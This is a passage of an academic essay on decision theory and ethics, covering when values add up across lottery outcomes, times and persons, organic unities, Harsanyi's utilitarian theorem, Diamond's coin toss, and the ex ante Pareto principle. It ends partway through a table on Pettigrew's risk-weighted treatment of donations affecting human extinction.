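Taking logarithms is harmless only if utilities represent only the order of preferences. Suppose that someone's utility for x and y is xy, and that she maximises its expected value. She can have x = 1 and y = 10 for certain, or a gamble with an even chance of x = y = 1 or x = y = 10. The certain option has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 50.5, so she takes the gamble. If we used the base-10 logarithm of xy as her utility instead, both options would have an expected utility of 1 and she would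 be indifferent. The sum log x + log y represents her preferences among certain options, but the utility function that explains her attitude to risk is xy, which isn't a sum.

According to *The Separability Theorems* (2017), all the additive functions that represent a given ordering are linear transforms of one another. The additive scale is therefore fixed except for its zero and unit, like the scale that Ramsey and von Neumann and Morgenstern got from lotteries, but the two scales needn't be the same. The additive scale also needn't measure how strongly a person wants things, and Weirich warns that an additive representation of her preferences doesn't prove that her degrees of desire are additive.

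### Outcomes that exclude each other

The case for adding is strongest when the parts are the possible outcomes of a lottery. Only one of them will happen, so they seem unable to affect each other's value. Buchak denies that the lottery's value must therefore be a sum.

Even if separability holds here, it doesn't establish expected utility. The theorem gives a sum with a different function for each state of the world, and these functions might have nothing to do with probability. To get probabilities, we also have to assume that some of the agent's preferences stay the same from one state to another. Mongin and Pivato derive probabilities for an agent who faces two sources of uncertainty. They assume that neither source provides information about the other, and that the agent's preferences about each are the same however the other turns out.

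### Times in a life

Economists often value a stream of consumption with a discounted sum, for which Tjalling Koopmans gave axioms in 1960:

u(x₁) + δ × u(x₂) + δ² × u(x₃) + …

Here xₙ is what someone consumes in period n, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later periods count for less. Separability over times leads to a sum with a function for each period, but those functions could differ. The discounted form also requires that she rank two streams the same way if both are delayed by one period.

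Unlike the outcomes of a lottery, the times in a life all happen, so they can easily affect each other's value. Someone who likes variety wants to see a film tonight if she is going to a concert tomorrow, and wants to go to a concert tonight if she is seeing a film tomorrow. Her evenings are like gloves. She may also care whether her life improves. Suppose that a life has three stages, and that she values it at the total happiness of the stages minus the size of every fall from one stage to the next:

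| First two stages | Last stage 6 | Last stage 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 3, then 5 | 14 | 11 − 2 = 9 |
| 5, then 3 | 14 − 2 = 12 | 11 − 2 = 9 |

If the last stage will be 6, she prefers the first two stages to be 3 then 5 rather than 5 then 3, because her life then gets steadily better. If the last stage will be 3, she is indifferent between the two orders, because her happiness falls by 2 either way. A weighted sum can favour later stages, but it would then favour "3, then 5" whatever came afterwards. Her preferences are complete and transitive, and it is hard to see what mistake she is making.

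In *The value of living longer*, Broome compares two possible histories of a society. In each, exactly two people are alive at any time, and everyone is equally happy throughout their lives, but people live twice as long in the first history as in the second. At every moment, the two histories contain the same number of people at the same level of happiness, so they would be equally good if times were separable. But the first history seems better, and evaluating each moment separately misses the difference in how long people live.

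A utilitarian who adds up everyone's happiness across all times would accept that the histories are equally good. Broome calls people who hold that times are separable "separatists". They can value another year of life, but no more for someone already alive than for a new person who replaces her. Broome grants that arguments about personal identity might support this view, but rejects it as implausible. Economists who count a society's later wellbeing for less than its earlier wellbeing face the same problem. The Global Priorities Institute's seminar announcement *Population, separability, and discounting* explains that such discounting makes sense only if every piece of wellbeing has a date, which makes it hard to account for the value of extending lives.

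### Persons

Broome finds it much more plausible that lives are separable, so that we can value each person's life on its own and then work out the value of the whole distribution. He bases this on the principle that overall good depends only on how well off individuals are. But the principle doesn't imply that we should add. Suppose that an egalitarian values a distribution at its total wellbeing minus half the gap between the best-off person and the worst-off. She is choosing levels for Ann and Bob, and her choice won't affect Cara:

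| Ann and Bob | Cara has 4 | Cara has 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 12 − 0 = 12 | 14 − 1 = 13 |
| 3 and 6 | 13 − 1.5 = 11.5 | 15 − 1.5 = 13.5 |

Suppose someone who values equality is choosing between giving Ann and Bob 4 each and giving Ann 3 and Bob 6. If Cara has 4, she prefers the first option, because everyone is then equal. If Cara has 6, she prefers the second. She also thinks it is always better for any one of them to have more, whatever the others have, so each life is separable from the rest. But Ann and Bob as a pair aren't separable from Cara, because which option is better for the pair to have depends on how much Cara has. The value of the whole therefore can't be a sum of the values of the three lives.

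Someone can favour the badly off without this kind of interaction. A prioritarian thinks that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. She might add up the square roots of people's wellbeing. "4 and 4" then scores 4 and "3 and 6" scores about 4.18, so she prefers the second whatever Cara has. She still prefers "4.5 and 4.5" to "3 and 6", although the totals are the same. Broome (2015), in *Equality versus Priority*, distinguishes prioritarianism from egalitarianism by its additive form, and argues that the two views must sometimes give different answers. Fleurbaey (2015), in an article with the same title, questions how much the distinction matters. He argues that people can value both equality and separability, so some egalitarians and prioritarians may rank distributions identically for different reasons.

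Buchak takes an intermediate view in *Relative Priority*. She denies that inequality is bad in itself, but gives more weight to the good of people who are worse off, because they are worse off than others. The weight of Ann's good then depends on how well off Bob and Cara are, much as the weight of a prize in Buchak's theory of risk depends on the other prizes in the lottery.

A well-known argument for separability over persons concerns people who died long ago. Suppose that a couple could have a child whose wellbeing would be 5, and that they want to maximise the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If the average without the child is 4, they should have the child, and if it is 6, they shouldn't. They might therefore have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were, which seems absurd. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* traces this objection to Jeff McMahan in 1981 and the Egyptian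 example to Derek Parfit in 1984. The simplest way to avoid all objections of this kind is to make every person separable from every other. If we also assume completeness, continuity, that it doesn't matter who is who, and that it is better if some people gain and nobody loses, then the value of a population has the form

[f(w₁) − f(c)] + [f(w₂) − f(c)] + … + [f(wₙ) − f(c)]

where wᵢ is the wellbeing of person i and c is the level at which adding another person makes no difference to the total. Ordinary total utilitarianism has f(w) = w and c = 0, while a prioritarian chooses an f that rises more and more slowly.

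The objection is convincing against averaging over all of history. But it supports separating the living from the dead, while the egalitarian is concerned about Ann, Bob and Cara, who may be neighbours. Parents could reasonably ignore the Egyptians and still care whether their child would be much poorer than everyone else at school. *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* also accepts that some violations of separability are less objectionable than others.

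### Organic unities and the additive fallacy

The philosopher G. E. Moore warned in 1903 against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He called wholes that break this rule organic unities. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of a team of mediocre footballers who play so well together that they beat a team of brilliant individualists. Brown also discusses Immanuel Kant's view that it is better for a virtuous person to be happy but better for a vicious person to be unhappy. With some illustrative values from Brown, it looks like this:

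| | Happy | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|
| Virtuous | 6 | 4 |
| Vicious | 0 | 2 |

Happiness adds 2 to the value of a virtuous person's situation but subtracts 2 from the value of a vicious person's, so we can't score happiness separately from character.

Many arguments about ethics also rest on an unstated assumption that the parts can be evaluated separately and added. In 1975, the philosopher James Rachels compared two men who each set out to drown an innocent cousin. One does so, while the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two men seem equally bad, and Rachels inferred that the bare difference between killing and letting die makes no moral difference in euthanasia either. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, challenged arguments of this kind. If each feature of an act added a fixed amount to how wrong it is, comparing two cases that differ in only one feature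 would reveal that feature's amount. But the effect of one feature may depend on the others, just as a light switch does nothing during a power cut but works at other times. Perhaps the men's murderous motives make the difference between killing and letting die unimportant in their case, while in a hospital it is important. Rachels may still be right about euthanasia, but he needs more than one pair of cases to show it.

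### Choosing different parts

Defenders of adding can reply that these examples divide things into the wrong parts. If the value of the wine depends on the food, we should score the meal as a whole, and then perhaps add the scores of different meals. This is often sensible, but each time we do it, the claim about adding gets weaker. If we keep combining parts that interact, we may end up with a single part, and then the claim is trivially true because there is nothing left to add.

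Another method is to count an interaction as something that happens to one of the parts. Broome argues that inequality is bad because it is unfair to particular people, so it should count as a loss in their wellbeing. In the egalitarian's example, if Ann has 3, Bob has 6 and Cara has 4, we can subtract the 1.5 for inequality from the wellbeing of Ann, who is worst off. That leaves her with 1.5, and the total is 1.5 + 6 + 4 = 11.5, which is the value the egalitarian gave. If several people are worst off, we can split the deduction among them. Broome insists that a move like this needs justification. We could also divide the value of biodiversity among everyone's wellbeing, but this would be pointless unless biodiversity really made each person's life better.

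Counting unfairness as a personal harm seems reasonable, because the person treated unfairly has the complaint. But the interaction remains. *Treating Broome Fairly* explains that, on Broome's theory, whether someone has been treated fairly depends on how others have been treated, so we can't work out Ann's wellbeing without knowing what Bob and Cara have. We can add up people's wellbeing, but we can't value what each person receives separately and add the results. The theorems also become harder to apply, since nobody can suffer the unfairness of being the poorest person in a society where everyone has the same. Mongin and Pivato note that redescribing parts can sometimes make them independent of each other, but here it makes them less independent.

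Broome shows that the same method fails for the value of a long life. The obvious way to include it at each moment is to add the length of a person's life to her wellbeing throughout that life. He tests this on two societies that each have two people alive at any time. In one, everybody lives for two years. In the other, at any time one of the two people has a one-year life and the other has a three-year life:

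| | Two-year lives | One-year and three-year lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who share each 12 years of life | 6 | 8 |
| Average length of life | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Combined length of the two lives in progress | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 3 = 4 |

If long lives are valuable, the first society is better, since the same amount of living goes to fewer people. But the adjusted totals are equal at every moment. People who live longer are present at more moments, so this method counts them more often. Using the time each person has left gives the same result. Broome admits that someone might invent a better method, but any method that evaluates each moment separately seems likely to have this bias.

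We can always restore a sum if we let the value of each part depend on everything that came before it. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about artificial agents that learn from numerical rewards. If an agent maximises expected utility, we can define its reward at each step as the change in the utility of its history so far. For the woman who dislikes falls in happiness, a life of 5, 3 and 6 then has rewards of 5, 1 and 6, which add up to 12. The second reward is 1 rather than 3 because the fall from 5 to 3 subtracts 2.

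To make each reward depend only on the latest experience, Bowling and colleagues need an axiom beyond von Neumann and Morgenstern's. When there is no discounting, this axiom says that if an agent has an even chance of two histories, she doesn't care which one has an extra event added at the beginning. Suppose the histories are a holiday and a week at work, and the event is a tiring journey. She must be indifferent between a coin flip that gives her either "journey, then holiday" or "work" and one that gives her either "holiday" or "journey, then work". Someone for whom the journey would spoil the holiday but not the work will prefer the second coin flip. This violates the extra axiom, but she can still satisfy all of von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

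Brown goes further and shows that even Kant's view can be written as a sum, if the parts are propositions. The parts he uses say only which combination a person doesn't have. For the values above, they are:

- not both virtuous and happy: −2
- not both virtuous and unhappy: 0
- not both vicious and unhappy: 2
- not both vicious and happy: 4

Exactly three of these are true of each person. For a virtuous and happy person, they are the last three, which add up to 0 + 2 + 4 = 6. For a vicious and happy person, they are the first three, which add up to −2 + 0 + 2 = 0. The totals for the other two combinations are also right, and Brown proves that the method works for any values we give to the wholes.

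This looks like cheating, because we worked out the values of the parts from the values of the wholes. Brown replies that he is asking only whether the numbers can add up, and that such uninformative parts could not plausibly explain the value of the whole. He concludes that additivity is a significant claim only if some of the parts could exist on their own. A painting may be good because its two halves contrast. Either half could hang by itself, without the contrast, so the halves have values of their own that may not add up to the value of the painting. But nobody can be "not both virtuous and happy" without having one of the other three combinations, so we never have to decide what that part is worth alone.

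The claim that an ideally rational agent evaluates parts separately and adds the results is therefore incomplete until we specify the parts. Weirich likewise requires the parts to be specified in any claim that the value of a whole depends on the values of its parts, since such a claim may be true of one division and false of another. For example, someone buying a ticket in a raffle for gloves can add the values of the possible prizes, weighted by their probabilities, but value each pair as a whole instead of adding the values of the two gloves.

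## From expected utility to a sum over persons

Suppose someone ranks prospects for a group by their expected utility and never overrides a ranking that all the members share. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a proof that she must then value each prospect by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. His theorem makes it hard for an egalitarian to add across the possible outcomes of a lottery but refuse to add up the wellbeing of different people.

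Harsanyi meant this as a defence of utilitarianism. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) says that earlier utilitarians such as John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick argued for the doctrine but assumed that we should add up people's wellbeing.

### The theorem and its proof

Call the person who ranks prospects for the group the planner. The theorem makes three assumptions:

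- Each member's preferences between prospects satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so a utility function represents them.
- The planner's preferences satisfy the same conditions.
- Pareto for prospects: if every member is indifferent between two prospects, so is the planner. If some members prefer one and nobody prefers the other, the planner prefers it too.

Economists call the third assumption the ex ante Pareto principle, because it applies before anyone knows how a policy will turn out. The proof is easiest to follow with two people, Ann and Bob.

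1. Take any two prospects that give Ann the same expected utility as each other and also give Bob the same expected utility as each other. Both of them are indifferent, so the planner is too. The value she gives a prospect therefore depends only on Ann's expected utility, a, and Bob's, b. We can write it as F(a, b).
2. Suppose that a coin toss decides between a prospect worth (a, b) to them and one worth (c, d). Ann's expected utility is then the average of a and c, and Bob's is the average of b and d. The planner also maximises expected utility, so the toss is worth the average of F(a, b) and F(c, d) to her. The same holds for lotteries with unequal chances, so F of any weighted average is the weighted average of the Fs.
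3. A function with this property has to be a weighted sum plus a constant. Suppose that F(0, 0) = 0, F(1, 0) = 2 and F(0, 1) = 3. A lottery with a 0.2 chance of (1, 0), a 0.5 chance of (0, 1) and otherwise (0, 0) gives Ann 0.2 and Bob 0.5, and its value to the planner is 0.2 × 2 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.9. In general, F(a, b) = 2a + 3b.

With n people, the planner's utility for an outcome x has the form

W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x) + k

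The strict-preference part of the Pareto assumption ensures that the weights can all be positive. A sum of this kind makes every group of people separable from the rest, even though separability over persons is not one of the stated assumptions. This separability comes mostly from applying the independence axiom to both the members and the planner.

### Equal weights

A utilitarian counts everyone equally, but the theorem allows the planner to give Bob's utility one and a half times the weight of Ann's. It can't exclude this because the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we multiply Ann's utilities by 2 and Bob's by 3, the new numbers still represent the same preferences, and the planner's ranking becomes a simple sum with equal weights. Equal weights therefore mean nothing unless we can compare one unit of Ann's utility with one unit of Bob's. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional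 Welfare Analysis* (2024) makes this point about a version of the theorem for infinite populations, and proposes aggregating people's choices instead, which doesn't require a common scale.

Harsanyi's conclusion therefore needs two more assumptions, a common scale and impartiality. On a common scale, a gain from 0 to 1 is the same gain for everybody. Impartiality requires the planner to be indifferent when Ann and Bob swap positions, so F(1, 0) = F(0, 1) and the weights are equal.

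Harsanyi had a second argument, in which an observer ranks societies as she would if she had an equal chance of being in anyone's place. If she maximises expected utility, she ranks them by average utility, which gives everyone the same weight. But she too must compare being Ann with being Bob. The philosopher Brian Barry objected that nobody had given an adequate reason to identify moral judgements with the self-interested choices of someone who doesn't know who she is. The 1955 theorem avoids his objection, because its planner knows who everybody is and ranks prospects for them.

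### Diamond's coin toss

Harsanyi's theorem provoked a long debate about equality, and *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) lists an article by the economist Peter Diamond from 1967 among the contributions. Diamond's objection concerns a good that two people can't share. Suppose that Ann and Bob both need it, and that having it is worth 1 to either of them:

| | Heads | Tails |
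|---|---|---|
| Give it to Ann | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| Toss a coin for it | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

An impartial planner who follows Harsanyi gives both policies a value of 1. But the toss seems better, because it gives Bob a chance.

Diamond keeps the Pareto assumption but rejects independence for the planner. Pareto doesn't apply here, since the toss is better for Bob and worse for Ann than simply giving the good to Ann. Independence says that if giving the good to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob, then when we mix each option with an even chance of giving it to Ann, neither mixture is better than the other. The first mixture is certain to give the good to Ann and the second is the coin toss, so independence implies that the toss is no better than giving the good to Ann.

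Giving up independence isn't enough, though. Suppose that if Ann gets the good outright, Bob gets a consolation prize worth 0.01. Giving Ann the good then has a better result than the toss whichever way the coin lands, because the total is 1.01 instead of 1. If fairness matters more to the planner than this prize, she still chooses the toss, and so violates statewise dominance, the principle that a policy is better if its results are better in every state. Cibinel explains that, under weak assumptions, this principle and Pareto for prospects already imply a sum of individual utilities. Diamond's planner therefore has to reject something much harder to doubt than independence, unless the table leaves out part of what happens to Ann and Bob.

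Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength, and that this explains why lotteries can be fair. If Ann and Bob have equal claims to a good that only one of them can have, a coin toss gives each an equal chance, while giving the good to Ann outright ignores Bob's claim. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it and this unfairness is a harm to Bob worth −0.2, the outright gift has a total value of 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, and the toss has a value of 1. A planner can prefer the toss and still satisfy independence, because Bob going without after a fair toss is a different outcome from Bob going without having had a chance.

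The same move made sense of the parent with one car and two children, and it is convincing here for the same reason, since Bob has a complaint. It also has the same problem, because the theorem then needs a lottery that gives Bob a fair chance but can have "Bob never had a chance" as an outcome.

### Do these utilities measure wellbeing?

The economist Amartya Sen raised a different objection, which John Weymark later developed. Harsanyi's utilities represent people's preferences between prospects, whereas a utilitarian wants to add up how well people's lives go. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists use "utility" for both and that this has caused mistakes since the middle of the twentieth century.

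Suppose we could measure wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 100, and that Ann and Bob are both cautious about their own. Each of them maximises the expected square root of wellbeing, so each is indifferent between 25 for certain and an even chance of 0 or 100. Now let the planner choose between two outcomes:

| | Ann's wellbeing | Bob's wellbeing | Total wellbeing | Sum of utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
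| Unequal | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Equal | 36 | 36 | 72 | 6 + 6 = 12 |

With equal weights, Harsanyi's planner chooses the equal outcome, while someone who added up wellbeing would choose the unequal one. The planner maximises a sum, but not of wellbeing, and she chooses as a prioritarian would.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) report that Sen considered one of Harsanyi's two theorems to be "about utilitarianism in a rather limited sense" and the other to be "primarily a representation theorem". According to *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005), the criticism is that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory gives only ordinal utilities, while utilitarianism needs cardinal ones. Their theorem does give a cardinal scale, but only if we insist that agents maximise expected utility. As with the walker and her umbrella, we could instead assign Ann a utility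 of 100 rather than 10 and say that she maximises the expected square root of her utility. Her preferences don't determine which set of numbers measures how well off she is.

Broome's answer relies on what he calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, the claim that the best prospect for a person is the one with the greatest expectation of her good. If it is true, the utilities that represent which prospects are better for her also measure her good, and the theorem yields a sum of people's good. Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, argues for the hypothesis by considering different contexts together. The same utilities determine how to weigh good across uncertain outcomes and, by Harsanyi's theorem, across people, and Broome extends the reasoning to times. A single scale that works in all these contexts has a strong claim to be the scale of good. Weymark accepts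 that a related proposal by Broome and Mathias Risse identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doubts its normative force.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, questions whether there is an independent quantity for the utilities to measure. Sen and Weymark write as if "wellbeing" already named a precise quantity, so that we could ask whether utility corresponds to it. Greaves thinks the word has been indeterminate between several quantities. On this view, nothing about Ann's life makes it true that she has 100 units of wellbeing rather than 10, and Harsanyi has gone as far towards defending utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask.

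Greaves's answer seems right about wellbeing in the broad sense, which includes things as different as health and friendship. It is less convincing for a utilitarian who thinks that only pleasure matters and that pleasure comes in amounts, because the third column of the table would then describe a real quantity that the planner was not maximising. Whoever is right, the theorem restricts the planner by linking the value of avoiding risk with the value of avoiding inequality, as Broome explains in *General and Personal Good*. The planner in the table avoids inequality exactly as much as Ann and Bob avoid risk in their own lives. If they were neutral about risks to their wellbeing, she would have to be neutral about how it was distributed.

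### Equal prospects and unequal results

Many egalitarians want to go further, and favour equality even after we have allowed for people's caution about risk. Mahtani's *Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* contains a case that puts them in conflict with Pareto for prospects. Penelope is a doctor with one dose of a medicine. Two patients with the same acute illness, Alice and Belinda, are on their way to her, and she thinks each is equally likely to arrive first. A full dose would give a patient a wellbeing of 10, half a dose 4, and no medicine 0. She can give the whole dose to whoever arrives first or split it:

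| | Alice arrives first | Belinda arrives first | Expected wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | Alice 10, Belinda 0 | Alice 0, Belinda 10 | 5 each |
| Split | Alice 4, Belinda 4 | Alice 4, Belinda 4 | 4 each |

If Penelope gives the whole dose to the first arrival, the patients have equal prospects, but their results will be unequal. Suppose that, like the earlier egalitarian, she values an outcome at total wellbeing minus half the gap between the best-off and worst-off person. Giving the whole dose to the first arrival has a value of 10 − 5 = 5, whoever arrives first, and splitting it has a value of 8. To maximise expected value, she splits the dose, although giving it all to the first arrival would give both patients better prospects.

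The conflict doesn't depend on this formula. Suppose a planner prefers 5 each to 10 for one person and nothing for the other, and doesn't mind who gets the 10. A coin toss between the two unequal results gives each person an expected wellbeing of 5. By Pareto for prospects, the toss is exactly as good as 5 each for certain. But if she maximises expected utility, she must value the toss at the average of the two unequal results, and she likes both of them less than 5 each. She has to give up either Pareto for prospects or expected utility.

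Prioritarians face the same choice. Gustafsson (2022), in *Ex-ante prioritarianism violates sequential ex-ante pareto*, distinguishes a version that gives priority to people who do badly in the final outcome from one that gives priority to people with bad prospects. If Penelope uses square roots for this, the two versions disagree:

| | Priority by results | Priority by prospects |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16 | √5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 |
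| Split | √4 + √4 = 4 | √4 + √4 = 4 |

Judging by prospects respects both patients' interests only if Penelope decides before anyone arrives. If she waits until she can see that Alice is there, giving Alice the whole dose means prospects of 10 for Alice and 0 for Belinda, so she splits it. She would do the same if she saw Belinda. Both patients are then certain to get 4, although Penelope could have followed a plan that gave each an expected 5. As the title of Gustafsson's article suggests, the version designed to respect Pareto for prospects violates it over a series of choices. A utilitarian avoids this because a total of 10 is more than 8 both before and after the patients arrive.

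Broome's treatment of unfairness gives the egalitarian another response. If a patient who ends up with nothing suffers a harm of 5 because of the inequality, her wellbeing is −5 instead of 0. Each patient's expected wellbeing under "first come, first served" is then 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and Pareto for prospects favours splitting the dose. But this only works if an equal chance doesn't remove the harm, whereas Bob's complaint in Diamond's case was that he hadn't had a chance. Someone who thinks that a fair toss leaves the loser with no complaint can answer Diamond in Broome's way, but can't use the same unfairness to defend equality of results.

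The principle is hard to reject when we consider the patients one at a time, because Alice and Belinda would each ask Penelope not to split the dose. But Penelope also knows that someone will go without, and that this patient, whoever she is, would have been better off with half.

### Who has the prospects?

In *The ex ante pareto principle* (2017), Anna Mahtani turns this second thought into an objection to the principle itself. She argues that a person's prospects can depend on how we refer to that person. Suppose the receptionist rings to say that a Ms Smith has arrived and a Ms Jones will be late. Penelope knows that these are her two patients but not which is which. Under "first come, first served", Alice's prospects are 5. Ms Smith's are 10, even though she may be Alice, because Penelope is certain that Ms Smith will get the dose.

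The puzzle is a version of the philosopher Gottlob Frege's puzzle about the planet Venus. Someone who calls it Hesperus in the evening and Phosphorus in the morning may believe things about Hesperus that she doesn't believe about Phosphorus. In LSE's *Names that contain multitudes*, Mahtani compares this to one object casting two very different shadows.

For Alice and Belinda, "first come, first served" gives prospects of 5 and 5, and splitting gives 4 and 4, so splitting is worse according to Pareto for prospects. For Ms Smith and Ms Jones, "first come, first served" gives 10 and 0, and splitting gives 4 and 4, so the principle favours neither policy. Cases like this are very common, because Penelope can invent new names using anything she is uncertain about. If she has dropped a coin under the sofa, she can use "Frank" to name Chris if it landed heads and Dom if it landed tails, and "Fred"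 to name the other one. These names are artificial, but someone who had seen the coin could show her photographs of Frank and tell her his life story until she knew far more about Frank than about Chris.

*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* considers two ways to complete the principle:

- **One set of names is enough.** A policy is better if it gives better prospects under at least one suitable set of names. The principle then becomes almost equivalent to utilitarianism. Suppose a policy gives six people 6, 2, 1, 1, 1 and 1. By using an unseen die to assign new names, we can make each named person equally likely to be any of the six, with an expected wellbeing of 12/6 = 2. The policy with the larger total always gives everyone better prospects under names like these.
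- **Every set of names must agree.** A policy is better only if it gives better prospects under all suitable sets of names. Mahtani prefers this reading, on which Penelope may split the dose.

Requiring agreement between all the names would also block the proof of Harsanyi's theorem at its first step. A toss between "Ann 10, Bob 0" and "Ann 0, Bob 10" would no longer have to be as good as 5 each, because the prospects of "the winner" and "the loser" are 10 and 0. But Bovens (2024), in *The Reflection Principle and the Ex-Ante Pareto Principle*, objects that this requirement would prevent us from treating randomisation as a fair way to allocate things. We value a toss because it gives people equal chances, but a person described as "the loser" has no chance of winning.

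In *Ex Ante Pareto and the Opaque-Identity Puzzle* (2025), Gustafsson and Kacper Kowalczyk answered Mahtani with a different solution that keeps the principle. They support it by comparing it with a standard solution to a similar puzzle in quantified epistemic logic, which studies what people know about individuals. Penelope knows that the first patient will get the dose, but it doesn't follow that there is a particular person she knows will get it. One standard treatment in that logic allows the inference only if she knows who the first patient is. A parallel restriction on prospects would exclude "Ms Smith" if Penelope has no idea who that is. Mahtani's photographs pose a problem for any such restriction, since they suggest that knowing who someone is can be a matter of degree.

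Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also argue that the puzzle would do limited damage to ethics and welfare economics even if it remained unsolved. This seems right about Harsanyi's theorem, whose proof needs only one set of names. An egalitarian who agrees that Penelope should respect the prospects of Alice and Belinda under those names can't avoid the theorem's conclusion by pointing out that Alice and Belinda also have other names. She has to explain why the prospects of "whoever goes without" matter too, and her explanation would be an argument for caring about results.

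### Weaker assumptions

A planner's ranking can still be a sum over persons when some of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions fail. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) generalises the theorem to people and planners who violate continuity, completeness or both. Independence still makes the planner's ranking linear, but the values she adds need not be single real numbers. Suppose Ann and Bob each care first about their chance of surviving an operation and consider comfort only to break ties. Each prospect can then be written as a pair, with the chance of survival first and comfort second. If Ann's is (0.9, 3) and Bob's is (0.8, 5), the planner can add them to get (1.7, 8). She then compares totals the same way, by survival first and by comfort only if survival is tied.

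The planner can also aggregate incomplete preferences. If it takes two utility functions to represent Ann's preferences, the planner can add Bob's utility to each of them and prefer one prospect to another only when it has a higher value on both sums. The planner then has preferential gaps too, but Ann and Bob are still separable within each sum.

The Pareto assumption doesn't have to hold exactly either. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that a planner who violates it only slightly must still use a rule close to a weighted sum. So an egalitarian who maximises expected utility can't make equality important just by overriding people's shared preferences in a few trivial cases.

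Risk weighting makes more of a difference. Suppose that Harsanyi's impartial observer imagines an equal chance of being either of Penelope's patients, but follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p². If the whole dose goes to the first arrival, the observer has an even chance of 10, which is worth 0.5² × 10 = 2.5 to her. Splitting the dose is worth 4, so she prefers to split it. If Alice and Belinda weight risks the same way, each also values an even chance of the whole dose at 2.5 and prefers to split it. Penelope can then choose the equal result without overriding either patient's preferences.

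## Which claims can be held without the others

Utilitarians often accept all five claims, but only a few of the claims follow from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* divides classic utilitarianism itself into eleven claims, including that only consequences matter, that pleasure is the only good, and that we should maximise total rather than average welfare. Most pairs of these are logically independent, so someone can accept one and reject the other. The five claims about ideal rationality are more closely connected than that.

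### The implications that hold

In their usual forms, causal and evidential decision theory both require an agent to maximise expected utility, and differ only about which probabilities she should use. In 1999 James Joyce proved a representation theorem that covers both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it yields one theory or the other depending on how we interpret its probabilities. But an agent can maximise expected utility without following either theory, as functional decision theorists do.

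The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides expected utility theory into three components: a utility function, a probability function, and a rule for combining them. An agent who accepts all three has values that real numbers can represent, and she adds up the utilities of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. But she could replace any one component and keep the others. Buchak, for example, changes the rule. Someone who can't compare two careers may need a set of utility functions instead of a single one, and someone who has no idea what is in Ellsberg's mystery urn may need a set of probability functions.

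Maximising expected utility doesn't determine what the utilities depend on, so it implies neither neutral consequentialism nor a sum over persons.

### Four options for two people

We can show which other combinations are possible by asking how different agents would rank four options for Ann and Bob. Suppose that we can measure welfare on a common scale and that a fair coin settles anything uncertain:

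| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Ann 5, Bob 5 | Ann 5, Bob 5 |
| One winner | Ann 10, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 10 |
| Both or neither | Ann 11, Bob 11 | Ann 0, Bob 0 |
| Ann only | Ann 12, Bob 0 | Ann 12, Bob 0 |

The first agent is a utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare. The second is a cautious utilitarian who also adds up Ann's and Bob's welfare, but applies Buchak's formula, with r(p) = p², to the total. The third is an egalitarian who maximises expected utility, where the utility of an outcome is twice the welfare of whoever has less. The fourth is an arbitrator who ranks two options unless Ann's expected welfare favours one and Bob's favours the other.

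| | Equal shares | One winner | Both or neither | Ann only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 10 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Cautious utilitarian | 10 | 10 | 5.5 | 12 |
| Egalitarian | 10 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| Arbitrator | (5, 5) | (5, 5) | (5.5, 5.5) | (12, 0) |

All five claims can be true of the utilitarian. Each of the other agents rejects something that she accepts.

### Adding welfare without maximising expected utility

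The cautious utilitarian disagrees with the utilitarian only about "both or neither", the only option whose total welfare is uncertain. It gives an even chance of a total of 22, which is worth 0.5² × 22 = 5.5 to her. She is a neutral consequentialist and adds welfare across persons, but she doesn't maximise expected utility.

Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, applies this combination to donations that affect the survival of humanity. For the sake of argument, he assumes that the value of a future is the total pleasure in it minus the total pain, and he uses Buchak's theory to deal with risk. A donation to a fund that works for a long and happy future makes such a future more likely. But it also slightly raises the chance of a long and miserable one, because the fund might succeed only in making the future long. The numbers below are invented, but the changes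 in probability are in the proportions that Pettigrew uses:

| Future | Total welfare | Chance without donation | Chance with donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 100 | 0.100 | 0.103 |
| Long and mediocre | 10 | 0.300 | 0.302 |
| Extinction within a century | 1 | 0.500 | 0.494 |
| Long and miserable | −100 | 0.100 | 0.101 |

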